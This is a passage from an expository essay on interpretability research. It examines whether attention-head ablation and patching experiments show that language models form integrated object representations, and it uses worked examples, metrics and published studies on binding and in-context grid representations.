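# Whether attention-head experiments show that language models use integrated object representations

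## What it means to represent an object as one unit

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word. To predict well, it often has to keep track of things the text has just introduced. Suppose the input begins "the table is small and orange and the phone is green and big" and continues "so the color of the phone is". A capable model predicts "green". It cannot recall this from its training text, since this phone is described only in the input, where "orange" also appears as a possible answer. The model needs some form of binding, which means keeping track of which features belong to which object.

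The example comes from *Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations*, which describes two ways a model might answer the question. The model might build an integrated object representation, which jointly encodes several features of one object at one particular place in the sequence, so that "green" and "big" are stored together as a description of the phone. Or it might hold feature-specific representations, each of which encodes a single feature and is stored separately from the others, and retrieve the colour when asked for it. Both methods produce the answer "green", so researchers cannot distinguish them from the output alone. They have to examine and alter the model's internal states, and what they may conclude depends a good deal on what they mean by "integrated" and "representation".

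### Token positions, the residual stream and attention heads

Virtually all modern language models are transformers, and the most common variant learns by predicting each next word from the words before it (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Such a model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as a code for that token. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer reads the vector at a position and adds something to it, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) discusses the proposal that the residual stream serves as a communication channel, where one layer adds data that another layer uses. After the last layer, the vector at the final position determines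 the prediction. For the model to answer "green", information about that colour must therefore get from the middle of the sentence to its end.

Attention heads do the carrying. Each layer has several of them, and each head has two parts with separate learned weights. The query-key part selects positions. It computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each position that the head may read, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight its position receives. The value-output part determines what the head copies from there. If x_j is the vector at source position j, and a_ij is the weight that position i gives to it, the head adds to the vector at position i the sum, over all readable positions j, of

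a_ij × W_O W_V x_j

where W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. These matrices usually let through only part of a vector. A head can take the colour from a position and leave the size behind, so that what arrives at the end of the sentence need not reveal everything that the source position held. Each layer also has a feed-forward network, which works on every position separately and can combine what is already there in ways other than addition.

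Heads in successive layers can each perform part of a task. In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), a small transformer learned associative recall, in which the input lists pairs of items and the model must give the partner of one of them. Heads in layer 3 brought the two members of a pair together by copying, and heads in layer 4 selected the relevant pair. Similar copying could add "phone" to the vector at "green". That vector would still be a feature-specific representation, because it would contain only one of the phone's features, along with the name of the object.

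The direction of reading also limits where an integrated representation can form. A causal mask in the attention computation prevents each position from using information from later ones. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) describes the matrix of attention weights as lower-triangular, with zeros wherever a token would otherwise attend to a later one. In "the table is small and orange", then, at every layer the vector at "table" is the same whatever adjectives follow, so it cannot contain "small" or "orange". The vector at "small" can contain the table and its size, but both features can be combined only at "orange" or later. In "the small orange table", both adjectives precede the noun, so the vector at "table" can contain the object and both features. A researcher who examined only the noun in the first wording would find no integrated object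 representation there because of the word order.

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, demonstrated the constraint and a way around it. They gave the language model Mistral-7B sentences that began identically and ended differently. When the model reads each sentence once, the vectors for the shared beginning must be identical. When the researchers presented each sentence twice and took the vectors from the second copy, the vectors for the beginnings differed, and they were typically closer to each other when the sentences ended with a similar meaning. The vectors at a second mention can therefore include information that comes after the first. In the prompt about the table and the phone, the word "phone" in the question is such a second mention. It comes after every feature in the text, so its position is a natural place to look for a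 joint encoding.

### Why a plain sum loses the objects

The difficulty that any of these arrangements must overcome is the binding problem. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, define it as the inability of existing networks to combine, dynamically and flexibly, information that is spread across the network. A few small vectors make it concrete. Let red be (1, 0, 0, 0), blue (0, 1, 0, 0), square (0, 0, 1, 0) and circle (0, 0, 0, 1), and let a scene be the sum of everything in it. A red square and a blue circle give

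red + square + blue + circle = (1, 1, 1, 1).

A blue square and a red circle also give (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum records which features are present but not which ones belong to the same object. Greff and colleagues call this by its established name, the "superposition catastrophe". *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2022) describes the result as ghost objects, where a memory of a red square and a blue triangle fits a red triangle equally well.

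Multiplication repairs the damage. The outer product of a colour vector and a shape vector is a grid with one cell for every pairing of a colour with a shape. Red × square puts a 1 in the red-square cell and zeros elsewhere, so that

red × square + blue × circle

fills the red-square and blue-circle cells, while the opposite scene fills the other two. The grid also permits questions. Multiply it by the vector for square and the result is red. The price is size, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out, because the outer product of two vectors of length n has n² entries; for vectors of 4,096 numbers that is nearly 17 million. There are ways to squeeze the product back into n numbers, at the cost of an approximate read-out, but the evidence that trained networks use such schemes is mixed. Wattenberg and Viégas cite largely negative results for CLIP, a model of images and text, and some positive indications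 for recurrent networks.

Nor do products settle every case. *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* considers a little star next to a red star. By ordinary algebra

little × star + red × star = (little + red) × star,

and the right-hand side describes a single star, both little and red, just as well as it describes two. The remedy in that paper is to give each star its own frame, a label by which every property of that star is multiplied. The label has to tell the stars apart and need not describe either of them.

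A transformer can keep objects apart more simply, by using separate vectors. If one position contains red + square and another contains blue + circle, plain sums are enough. The superposition catastrophe can arise only when one vector combines features of several objects. Even then, the model doesn't have to multiply features. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme in which different matrices act as slots, so that A(red + square) + B(blue + circle) remains distinct from A(blue + square) + B(red + circle). This works only if each matrix is assigned to an object. If A marks colours and B marks shapes, both scenes become A(red + blue) + B(square + circle) and can't be distinguished.

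### Joint encoding, conjunctive codes and binding indices

The word "integration" covers at least three different arrangements, and the small orange table can illustrate them all.

In the least demanding sense of representing an object as one unit, the vector at one position contains several features. For example, it might contain simply the sum small + orange. The question about language models concerns this joint encoding, and the term "integrated object representation" requires nothing more.

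A conjunctive code is a code for a combination that is not the sum of the codes for its parts. A simple test follows from the definition. If a vector v encodes size and colour by addition alone, then replacing "small" with "big" changes it by the same amount whatever the colour is:

v(small, orange) − v(big, orange) = v(small, green) − v(big, green).

A conjunctive code breaks this equality, as the outer product does. Li, Fukuda and Barense (2022), in *Independent features form integrated objects*, cite work that attributes such a code to the perirhinal cortex, a region in the medial temporal lobe. Any position with a conjunctive code for size and colour also has a joint encoding, because it carries both features. But a position can carry both features without a conjunctive code, so recovering both from one position does not show that the code is conjunctive.

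Finally, each feature may stay at its own word's position and share a binding index, a tag with no content of its own, with the other features of the same object. The vector at "small" would contain small + tag 1 and the vector at "orange" would contain orange + tag 1, while "green" and "big" would each carry tag 2. A head whose query matched both tag 2 and colours would find "green", and no position would need to contain two features of the same object. Wattenberg and Viégas compare one version of this idea to a software pointer, which refers to a position in the sequence, and another to a shared identifier that links records in a database. They also cite early evidence that some transformers have such mechanisms.

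A joint encoding of an object's features and a shared index that links them predict different experimental results. If the only usable record of the table is a joint encoding at one position, erasing the vector there removes both its size and its colour. If an index links separate features, erasing the vector at "orange" should leave the size intact. One could fairly say that a shared index already represents the table as one thing, so the disagreement is partly about words.

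The question came into this field from psychology, where the concept of an object file goes back to work by Kahneman and colleagues in 1992. Caulfield, Halberda and Green (2026), in *Probing the language of perception*, describe an object file as a perceptual representation that sustains reference to an object over time and retains information about its features. Early findings suggested that memory stores whole objects. Li and colleagues recount that people detected changes among sixteen features as well as among four, as long as the sixteen belonged to only four objects. But people can also forget one feature of an object and remember another. In their own experiment, Li and colleagues asked 29 participants to reconstruct a remembered shape and colour in a single response. They found robust evidence that coarse memories of the two were integrated, but less evidence for the most precise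 memories, and concluded that people hold integrated and independent features at once. The task also matters. Chen, Kocsis and colleagues (2020), in *Object-based grouping benefits without integrated feature representations in visual working memory*, found that grouping parts into a figure by their orientation slightly improved memory for colour when both features might be relevant, but not when only colour was relevant.

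### Present, used in this task, used in general

A language model could have an integrated object representation without using it in a particular task. Three claims should be kept separate: that the model has the representation, that it uses it in the task under study, and that it uses it in general.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how several disciplines use the word "representation" and finds a similar division. On the most permissive usage, an internal state represents whatever it carries information about. On a stricter usage, the information must be relevant to a goal and in a format that some later process could use, which researchers commonly check by training a simple decoder to recover it. On the strictest usage, the state must actually affect later processing or behaviour. For example, when a person watches a field of moving dots and judges the overall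 direction, the nervous system may carry potentially useful information about the direction of individual dots and clusters, while only some of those states contribute to the judgement. A decoder that recovers both "green" and "big" from one position therefore supports only the claim that the information is present. Baker and colleagues also warn that proof that a system uses a state does not by itself reveal the state's format. An experiment may show that a position matters without showing whether its features form a sum or a conjunctive code.

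Philosophers have proposed criteria for representation that include how a system uses its internal states. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, counts an internal state as a representation of a feature if: (1) the state carries information about the feature, meaning that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature; (2) the system can exploit that information; (3) exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature; and (4) the state has a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Harding, whose 2023 account Yetman discusses, also requires information and use, but ties both to a particular task. Yetman objects that this explains too little, since a map of Toronto should help explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city, not just from Union Station to the Eaton Centre.

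The objection is reasonable as a point about what a representation is for. As a rule for reading experiments, though, Harding's restriction is the safer one, since an experiment observes a model on particular tasks, and a claim about general use has to be built up from several of them. (Harding further requires that a state be capable of misrepresenting. Yetman rejects this, on the ground that one and the same map can produce reliable success or reliable failure depending on how its owner reads it, and little in the present question turns on it.)

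A workable criterion is that a state at a token position is an integrated object representation, for a given set of questions, if it carries information about at least two features of one object and the model's answers about each feature depend on the matching information. Suppose, in the example of the table and the phone, that the vector at "big" encodes the phone as green and big. Changing the encoded colour to orange should make the model answer "orange" when asked for the phone's colour, and changing the encoded size to small should make it answer "small" when asked for the size. A drop in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because many kinds of damage can cause one. Questions about colour alone could not satisfy the criterion, because answering them doesn't require information about size.

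The three claims also support each other unequally. If a model uses a representation in some task, the representation is present, but a representation that the model does not use to name the colour of a phone may also be present, and may still matter when the question is which object is both green and big. The word "forming" in the title of *Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations* makes the title a claim about presence. The abstract concludes more cautiously that models do not rely on such representations to complete the task, which is a claim about use in one task.

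## What removing or isolating attention heads can show

Researchers remove either a few attention heads or all but a few, then check whether the model still answers correctly. It is easy to conclude too much from the results of either test.

### From paired prompts to a circuit

The procedure begins with two prompts that differ only in the fact under study. In the table-and-phone example, the original prompt describes an orange table and a green phone, and the altered prompt swaps the colours. Both ask for the phone's colour. The model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. The researchers then choose a metric m, commonly the logit difference, which here is the logit of "green" minus the logit of "orange". Suppose m is 4.0 on the original prompt and −4.0 on the altered one.

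The next step is activation patching. The researchers run the model on the original prompt and store the output of every head. They then run it on the altered prompt, overwrite the output of one head with the stored version, let the later layers compute as usual, and measure m again. The head's indirect effect is

indirect effect = m(after patching) − m(before patching).

If patching moves m from −4.0 to −1.0, the indirect effect is 3.0. Swapping the colours changed m by 8.0, so 3.0/8.0, or 37.5 per cent, of that change can pass through this head. This calculation is the simplest form of causal mediation analysis. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, use the same ratio for whole residual-stream vectors, where 0 means the patch did not change the model's preference and 1 means it restored the preference completely. The shares of different heads need not add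 up to 100 per cent. For example, if a head in layer 10 copies the colour to a position where a head in layer 20 reads it, patching either head can restore the same answer.

The researchers repeat this for every head, average over many pairs of prompts, and rank the heads. They then ablate the top head, the top two, the top four and so on, and compare the damage with that from equally many control heads, because removing enough heads of any kind will eventually hurt a model. Finally they turn the test round, keeping the top heads and ablating all the others under test. The heads they keep are the proposed circuit, a set of components meant to account for the behaviour. Its recovered share is

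(m(circuit) − m(all ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(all ablated)).

Suppose a full model has m = 4.0, and m falls to 0 when the researchers ablate every head under test. If the circuit alone gives m = 3.6, it recovers (3.6 − 0)/(4.0 − 0) = 0.9 of the metric. If removing only the circuit lowers m to 0.4, the removal eliminates (4.0 − 0.4)/(4.0 − 0) = 0.9 of the metric. The circuit is then largely sufficient and largely necessary for this task. If m instead stayed at 3.5 after the removal, the circuit would still be largely sufficient, but the rest of the model could do the task nearly as well without it. If the circuit alone gave 0.3 and removing it still lowered m to 0.4, it would be largely necessary but far from sufficient.

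The result here also depends on the metric. At m = 0.4 the model still ranks "green" above "orange", so its accuracy could be perfect even though its margin has fallen by nine tenths. And since 3.6 is an average, the circuit alone may give the wrong colour on some prompts.

### When two heads do the same job

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on false discoveries in this kind of research, describes a very small system in which the tests mislead. The system takes an input X that is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. Ablating A by setting it to 0 leaves the output correct, because B still copies X. The same holds for ablating B. Either component is sufficient, so neither is necessary. A alone, B alone, and the two together are therefore three circuits that each reproduce the system without error. Preferring the smallest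 circuit doesn't single one out, because A and B are equally small.

If the output is instead 1 only when A and B are both 1, setting either to 0 makes the system fail whenever X is 1, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient alone. The table shows that patching gives the opposite pattern from ablation when X is 1 in the original run and 0 in the altered one.

| Test | Either component suffices | The system needs both |
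|---|---|---|
| Patch A alone into the altered run | Output changes to 1 | Output stays 0 |
| Ablate A alone in the original run | Output stays 1 | Output falls to 0 |
| Ablate A and B in the original run | Output falls to 0 | Output falls to 0 |

A ranking by indirect effect would give a score of zero to two heads that the model needs jointly. Ablating single heads in the original run would detect this pair, but it would miss two heads that duplicate each other. Cumulative ablation detects the duplicates if both are near the top of the ranking. A study that reports only one of these ablation tests therefore leaves a known gap.

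More interventions can also distinguish between circuits that fit equally well. If we set A to 1 while X is 0 in the first system, the full system outputs 1, but the circuit consisting of B alone predicts 0. Only the circuit with both components predicts the result of every such intervention. It is easy to see which interventions to try in a system this small, but the same paper notes that finding them in a large network is an open problem.

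### What takes the place of a removed head

A researcher who removes a head has to replace its output with something, because later layers still need an input. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over many prompts. Counterfactual ablation uses the head's output on a single other prompt, such as the one with the colours swapped.

Suppose one coordinate of a head's output is 2.6 when the phone is green and 2.4 when it is orange. Mean ablation writes 2.5 there, which erases the colour and preserves everything the two cases share. If the phone is green, counterfactual ablation writes 2.4, which is evidence for the wrong colour. Zero ablation writes 0, a value that no prompt produces. The later layers learned to work with inputs near 2.5, and a value of 0 can push them outside their normal range, so the model may fail for reasons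 unrelated to colour.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found a similar case in individual feed-forward neurons rather than attention heads. The small model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz chose twelve neurons by their effect when set to zero. Zeroing all twelve cut the correct answer's margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons barely changed it. The effect also carried over to rephrased questions. But the margin hardly moved when Yavuz replaced the chosen neurons' values with their values on other capital questions, or with the mean of those values. The activations were typically about 2.5 in size and differed between questions by only about 0.12. The model therefore depended on these neurons for a nearly constant signal, which the comparison with random neurons could not have revealed, and Yavuz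 found no evidence that they carried information about the particular question.

Counterfactual ablation also has a weakness, because it can disrupt the answer without transferring specific content. In Yavuz's second experiment, models answered two-step questions. One, about *The Lion King*, had "Simba" as its intermediate answer and "Scar" as its final answer. Copying in twelve neurons' activations from the first-step question made Qwen3-1.7B prefer the intermediate answer in 10 of 11 cases, which suggests that specific content was transferred. But activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the margin, typically by 85 to 92 per cent across three models, so a good part of the effect required no information about Simba.

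Removing a head can also understate what it contributes in the intact model, because later components may compensate. Yavuz recounts that Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when researchers ablate the primary ones, and that McGrath and colleagues described a "Hydra effect", in which downstream layers make up for ablated ones. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to m, and a later head normally adds 0.5. If the later head adds 2.5 once the first is gone, m falls by only 1.0 rather than 3.0. This is slightly different from the case of A and B above, which both copy the input all the time, because a backup head changes its contribution in response to the removal.

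Zero ablation in reasoning models shows how hard such results are to interpret. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had been trained on a larger model's outputs to reason step by step. They identified heads that appeared in the circuits only after this training and zeroed about five to ten at a time. In the smaller model, this lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem out of thirty. Zeroing heads from a circuit for general-knowledge questions reduced the same model's scores to zero on the AIME and three other benchmarks, none of which tests general knowledge. In the larger model, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the AIME score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent.

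Park, Jeong and Kang regard a difference in performance after ablation as strong causal evidence that the heads form a critical part of the reasoning circuit, but their results support a weaker conclusion. A collapse to zero on every benchmark looks like general breakdown, and the larger model's higher scores after ablation show at least that it could solve these problems without the heads. It would be easier to tell whether ablation removed a specific function or disrupted the model more generally if they had also replaced the heads' outputs with means or with outputs from other prompts.

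### Whether a circuit is the only one

The small example contained duplicate components by design, but similar ambiguity arises in networks that were not designed that way. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They found several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour with zero error, and several valid interpretations of what a given circuit computes. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general reason for the second result. It shows formally that one circuit must have more than one faithful description, because an interpretation depends on the level of detail at which one describes the circuit.

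The evidence from language models is similar, though it varies between models. For two-step questions, Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons. When the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. This happened in 13 of 15 cases where the model's initial margin was small, but only 4 of 13 where it was large. Yavuz set the cutoff between small and large margins after seeing some of the results and treats the pattern as exploratory.

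*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices that an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. So we can't assume that alternative circuits are harmless because they all do the same thing, and a published circuit partly reflects its authors' choices.

The measured effects are still meaningful. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that once researchers have specified the model and the intervention, a head's indirect effect is a definite number, but it does not follow that the mechanism is located in that head. This matters for objects and features because, even if a set of heads that retrieve single features is sufficient to name the phone's colour, a second route through an integrated representation may also be sufficient. To rule out that the model relies on the second route, researchers have to show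 that the first set is also necessary.

### What a sufficient set of heads leaves in place

Attention heads called "sufficient" always work with other parts of the model, and most experiments that remove or isolate heads leave the feed-forward layers intact. If one of those layers formed a conjunctive code for green and big, the model could retain that code when only heads are ablated.

These experiments often leave the earlier positions intact as well. Suppose researchers ablate heads only where they write to the final position, and find ten heads that together recover 90 per cent of the metric. This shows that the ten heads can fetch the phone's colour from the earlier positions when those positions are unaltered. Heads in earlier layers, which the researchers did not ablate, may already have added "phone" to the vector at "green", or gathered both of the phone's features at "big". The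 colour that arrives at the final position does not show which of these happened, because a head can copy the colour without the size. Researchers would have to decode the vector at the source position to learn what it contains, and alter it to learn whether the model depends on that content.

The recovered share also doesn't measure how much the tested heads contribute in total. For example, m might be 4.0 in the full model and still 3.0 with every tested head ablated, because the intact parts supply most of the answer. A circuit that gives 3.9 would then have a recovered share of (3.9 − 3.0)/(4.0 − 3.0) = 0.9, but this is nine tenths of only a quarter of the metric. Readers can't tell this from the share unless the report also gives the two baselines.

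### A grid that may not produce the answers

A recent dispute concerns the difference between having a representation and using it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random to the cells of a grid. They then generated a random walk, moving to a neighbouring cell at each step and writing down its word. They gave the list to Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads each, which had to continue it with a word from a neighbouring cell. They measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid neighbours.

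They then averaged the model's vectors for each word over its recent occurrences and plotted the averages along the first two principal components, the two directions in which the averages vary most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. They also summed the squared distances between the vectors of words that were neighbours on the grid, and this sum reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb. They concluded that the model reorganises its representations to match the grid, and that this allows it to perform the task.

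A model could also succeed by copying. If "bird" once followed "apple", the two are neighbours, and "bird" is a safe answer the next time "apple" appears. Park and colleagues considered this and compared the model with a copier that succeeds as soon as it has seen the current word once. In their simplified calculation, with n words and a context of length l, the copier's accuracy is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l,

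or about 64 per cent for 25 words after 25 steps. Neither this curve nor one for a copier that needs two sightings matched the model, whose accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster. The comparison excludes two idealised copiers. A transformer that copies imperfectly, and improves as examples accumulate, could follow a different curve.

Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes such a mechanism, made up of two kinds of head that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. A previous-token head copies information about each word into the vector of the word after it. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, its vector now contains information about "apple". When "apple" appears again, an induction head uses that information to attend to "bird" and raises its probability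 as the next word. To find these heads, Arditi gave the model 32 random tokens followed by the same 32 again. On this input, induction heads attend from a repeated token to the token after its first occurrence, and previous-token heads attend one step back. Arditi ranked all 1,024 heads on both patterns and zero-ablated the strongest.

| Heads ablated | Approximate accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
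| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Preserved |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |

After the top 32 induction heads were removed, accuracy fell by more than half but the grid remained, so the grid alone is not enough to perform the task. Arditi suggests that the grid may be a by-product of copying. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so a head that adds the preceding word's vector to the current one will, on average, mix each word with all its neighbours. Arditi drew a random vector of 4,096 numbers for each of 16 words and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. After this one step, the plot showed a clear grid.

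The ablation does not quite prove that, because if the induction heads were the components that read the grid, removing them would also spoil the answers and leave the grid in place. Arditi acknowledges that his toy model also has limits. It adds whole vectors, while a real head adds only a projection of them, and it does not explain why the grid becomes visible so late in the sequence when previous-token heads work from the start.

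To test the geometry directly, Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, combined the main directions of the grid from ten runs into a three-dimensional subspace and removed it from the residual stream. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same size had no visible effect. Removing the 32 strongest copying heads lowered accuracy to 28 per cent, and removing the subspace as well lowered it to 20, close to the chance level of 18.8. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how the copying heads contribute. Ransome also says Arditi destroyed the grid by ablating induction heads, but Arditi's result was for previous-token heads.

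Park and colleagues had already run an experiment of this kind, which tested whether the model would give a specific answer rather than whether its performance would get worse. They shifted the current word's vector along two principal components to where another word's vector normally lies. On the grid, the shift raised the share of top predictions that were valid neighbours of that other word from 17 to 57 per cent. They claim only that the components play "some" causal role.

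Both results show that the model uses information in these directions, but it is less clear that it uses them as a map. An induction head relies on information about which word came before a given position, and according to Arditi, the same information produces the grid. Removing the subspace may therefore damage the copying circuit's input. Similarly, shifting one word's vector towards another's may make the model treat the first word as the second, and ordinary copying would then produce the second word's neighbours.

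Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that the model both copies from the prompt and infers the structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring and found both layouts in the residual stream at once, in separate directions. Replacing the final position's vector in a ring prompt with the one from a grid prompt almost completely transferred the preference for grid neighbours, even for pairs that had never occurred in the ring prompt. But those pairs could have occurred in the grid prompt, and by a late layer the vector may contain a prediction made by copying. They also took a single direction that separates grid from ring and added it to vectors in ring prompts. This recovered 45 per cent of the difference between the two, while random directions recovered almost nothing, which is better evidence for some representation of the layout as a whole. They did not ablate individual heads.

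A test with new transitions would test for copying more directly, since the model would have nothing to copy. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) gave a model walks on a 6 × 6 grid, followed by short test walks it had not seen, and included a condition designed to separate copying from learned structure. It concludes that the model does not rely solely on copying. *Context Is King* (2026) likewise reports patching results in which a relational map set by the context affects the answers. Both claims are compatible with copying heads accounting for most of the model's performance on the original task.

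Results are mostly negative on whether models can use the grid for anything else. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. The models reliably continued a walk placed at the start of their own reply, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and other tokens separated it from the reply, even though the geometry was about equally good. The researchers also showed the models examples of a rule, such as mapping each word to the one two cells below it, and asked them to apply it to a new case. On a 4 × 4 grid, the models reached about 40 per cent accuracy. Some exceeded 75 per cent when given every word's coordinates in plain text, so those models could apply the rule itself. Lepori and colleagues call the representations largely "inert" in these tasks.

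The geometry may still play a part in the original task. But the dispute does show that a clear, decodable structure can survive while the behaviour it seemed to explain largely fails, and that a model can have such a structure and make little use of it elsewhere. Finding an integrated object representation by decoding would leave the same doubt about whether the model uses it.

### Circuits in models of different sizes

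The fifth head of layer 12 in one model has no special relation to the fifth head of layer 12 in another. A circuit therefore carries over between models only in the sense that heads of the same kind perform the same steps. Researchers have to repeat the search and the ablations in each model to show that this happens.

Researchers have repeated only part of the work on graph tracing. Park and colleagues saw similar geometry in models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and Lepori and colleagues saw it in models with up to 27 billion. Arditi ablated heads and Ransome removed a subspace, both in Llama-3.1-8B. There is therefore more evidence across model sizes for the representation than for the circuit that may explain it.

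The same ablation sometimes has different effects in models of different sizes. In *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered all four benchmark scores at 1.5 billion parameters but raised three of the four at 7 billion. Part of this difference may be noise, because some of the benchmarks have so few problems. The location of heads also varies with the model family. After further training on worked solutions, new heads appeared mostly in the middle and late layers of a Qwen model and in the early and middle layers of a Llama model of similar size.

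Yavuz's results on neurons are more encouraging, but they cover a narrow range of model sizes. The same procedure changed the answers in three model families of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using different neurons in each. Within a single model, a group of neurons chosen for one two-step question also worked on rephrasings of that question but had much weaker effects on other questions. A circuit can therefore fail to carry over to a similar question even within the same model.

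## Looking up one feature of an object at a time

In *Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations*, a poster at the CogInterp workshop at NeurIPS 2025, Simon Jerome Han and James McClelland applied causal mediation analysis to questions like the one about the phone's colour. The model reads about several objects with several features and then has to supply the requested feature. They found a small set of attention heads in the model's upper layers that search for the relevant feature and copy it. These heads were both sufficient and necessary for the task. Han and McClelland conclude that language models do not rely on integrated object representations to complete it.

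The abstract does not give the model's name or size, the number of heads, their exact layers, the type of ablation or any scores, so readers can assess the reasoning but not the strength of the result. "Necessary" could mean that accuracy fell to chance or only by half. If Han and McClelland used zero ablation, part of the drop may have been unrelated to colour.

### How a head can find the right colour

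When a head at the final position i searches for a feature, the score for the match between its query and the key at position j (leaving out a scaling factor) is

(W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j).

If both vectors are sums of parts, the score is also a sum, with one term for each pair of parts. As an invented example, suppose the vector at the final position contains "a colour is wanted" and "phone". Suppose also that an earlier head has added each object's name to the positions of its adjectives, so the vector at "green" contains the colour and "phone". If a match on the kind of feature adds 3 to the score and a match on the object adds another 3, "green" gets 6 from these two matches. The model then exponentiates the scores at all positions and divides each result by their total to get the attention weights.

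| Source position | Kind of feature | Object | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.907 |
| "orange" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.045 |
| "big" | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.045 |
| "small" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The head reads almost entirely from "green", although no position contains two features of the phone. If the question asks for the phone's size, the first match selects the sizes instead of the colours, and the same head reads from "big". The head could match the object by binding ID vectors instead of its name. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2024) found these vectors at the positions of entities and their attributes.

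Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread have introduced a way to decompose attention computations. Their earlier attribution graphs, which map how parts of a model influence one another, omitted key information about these computations. For heads like those Han and McClelland studied, a decomposition could show which terms of the attention score pick out "green".

### Why it matters what the heads copy

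Suppose an ablation had shown only that ten heads are necessary for naming the phone's colour. Those heads might copy everything the model has stored about the phone, leaving later layers to pick out the colour. They might copy only the word "phone". Or they might supply a nearly constant signal that the model needs to answer any question, as the neurons in Yavuz's first experiment did. Removing the heads would make accuracy collapse in all these cases.

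Han and McClelland claim, more specifically, that the heads copy feature-specific representations depending on which feature the question is about. This counts against the idea that the heads copy a complete record of the phone to the final position, which would include both "green" and "big" whether the question was about colour or size. Researchers can check this by changing the phone from big to small while still asking for its colour. This would change the output of a head that copies the whole record, but not the output of one that copies only the colour.

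The structure of attention strengthens the claim. The question can change how much weight a head gives to a position in the description, but it can't change the head's value and output matrices or the vector at that position, which comes before the question. So the head always copies the same content from a given position, in larger or smaller amounts. If one head copies "green" for the colour question and "big" for the size question, it must be reading from different positions rather than from a single record of the phone at one position.

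This argument works only if the same head is used for both questions. A model could have some heads that copy colours and others that copy sizes, with each group taking its feature from a shared record. The abstract is compatible with either arrangement. The argument also doesn't apply to source positions inside the question. In "so the color of the phone is", the word "color" comes before "phone", so the vector at that second "phone" can depend on which feature the question is about.

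The tests of necessity and sufficiency show more than the copied content could by itself. The model fails without these heads, so no other route is strong enough to produce the answer alone, at least under the ablation that Han and McClelland used. An integrated representation could therefore contribute only if its contents passed through heads that copy one feature at a time. Building one for this purpose also seems to offer little benefit, because a transformer can read every earlier position directly and doesn't need to gather the phone's colour and size in one place before a question about the colour arrives.

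### Two mechanisms with the same ablation scores

A head that copies one feature may still read it from a position that contains several. Two hypothetical mechanisms for the prompt about the table and the phone illustrate this. In mechanism A, the last heads read "green" at its own position, where the vector contains the colour and the name of the phone but not the phone's size. In mechanism B, heads in lower layers first copy the colour to the position of "big", which then contains a joint encoding, green + big. The last heads read that position, but their value and output matrices copy only the colour from it.

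In the table, m is again the logit difference between "green" and "orange", and the numbers are illustrative. For the last two rows, researchers take a vector from a prompt that swaps the two colours and insert it at the same position, just before the layer that contains the last heads.

| Measurement | Mechanism A | Mechanism B |
|---|---|---|
| m in the full model | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| m without the last heads | 0.2 | 0.2 |
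| m with the last heads but no other upper-layer heads | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Attention weight on "green" | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| Attention weight on "big" | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| m after patching the position of "green" | −3.6 | 3.9 |
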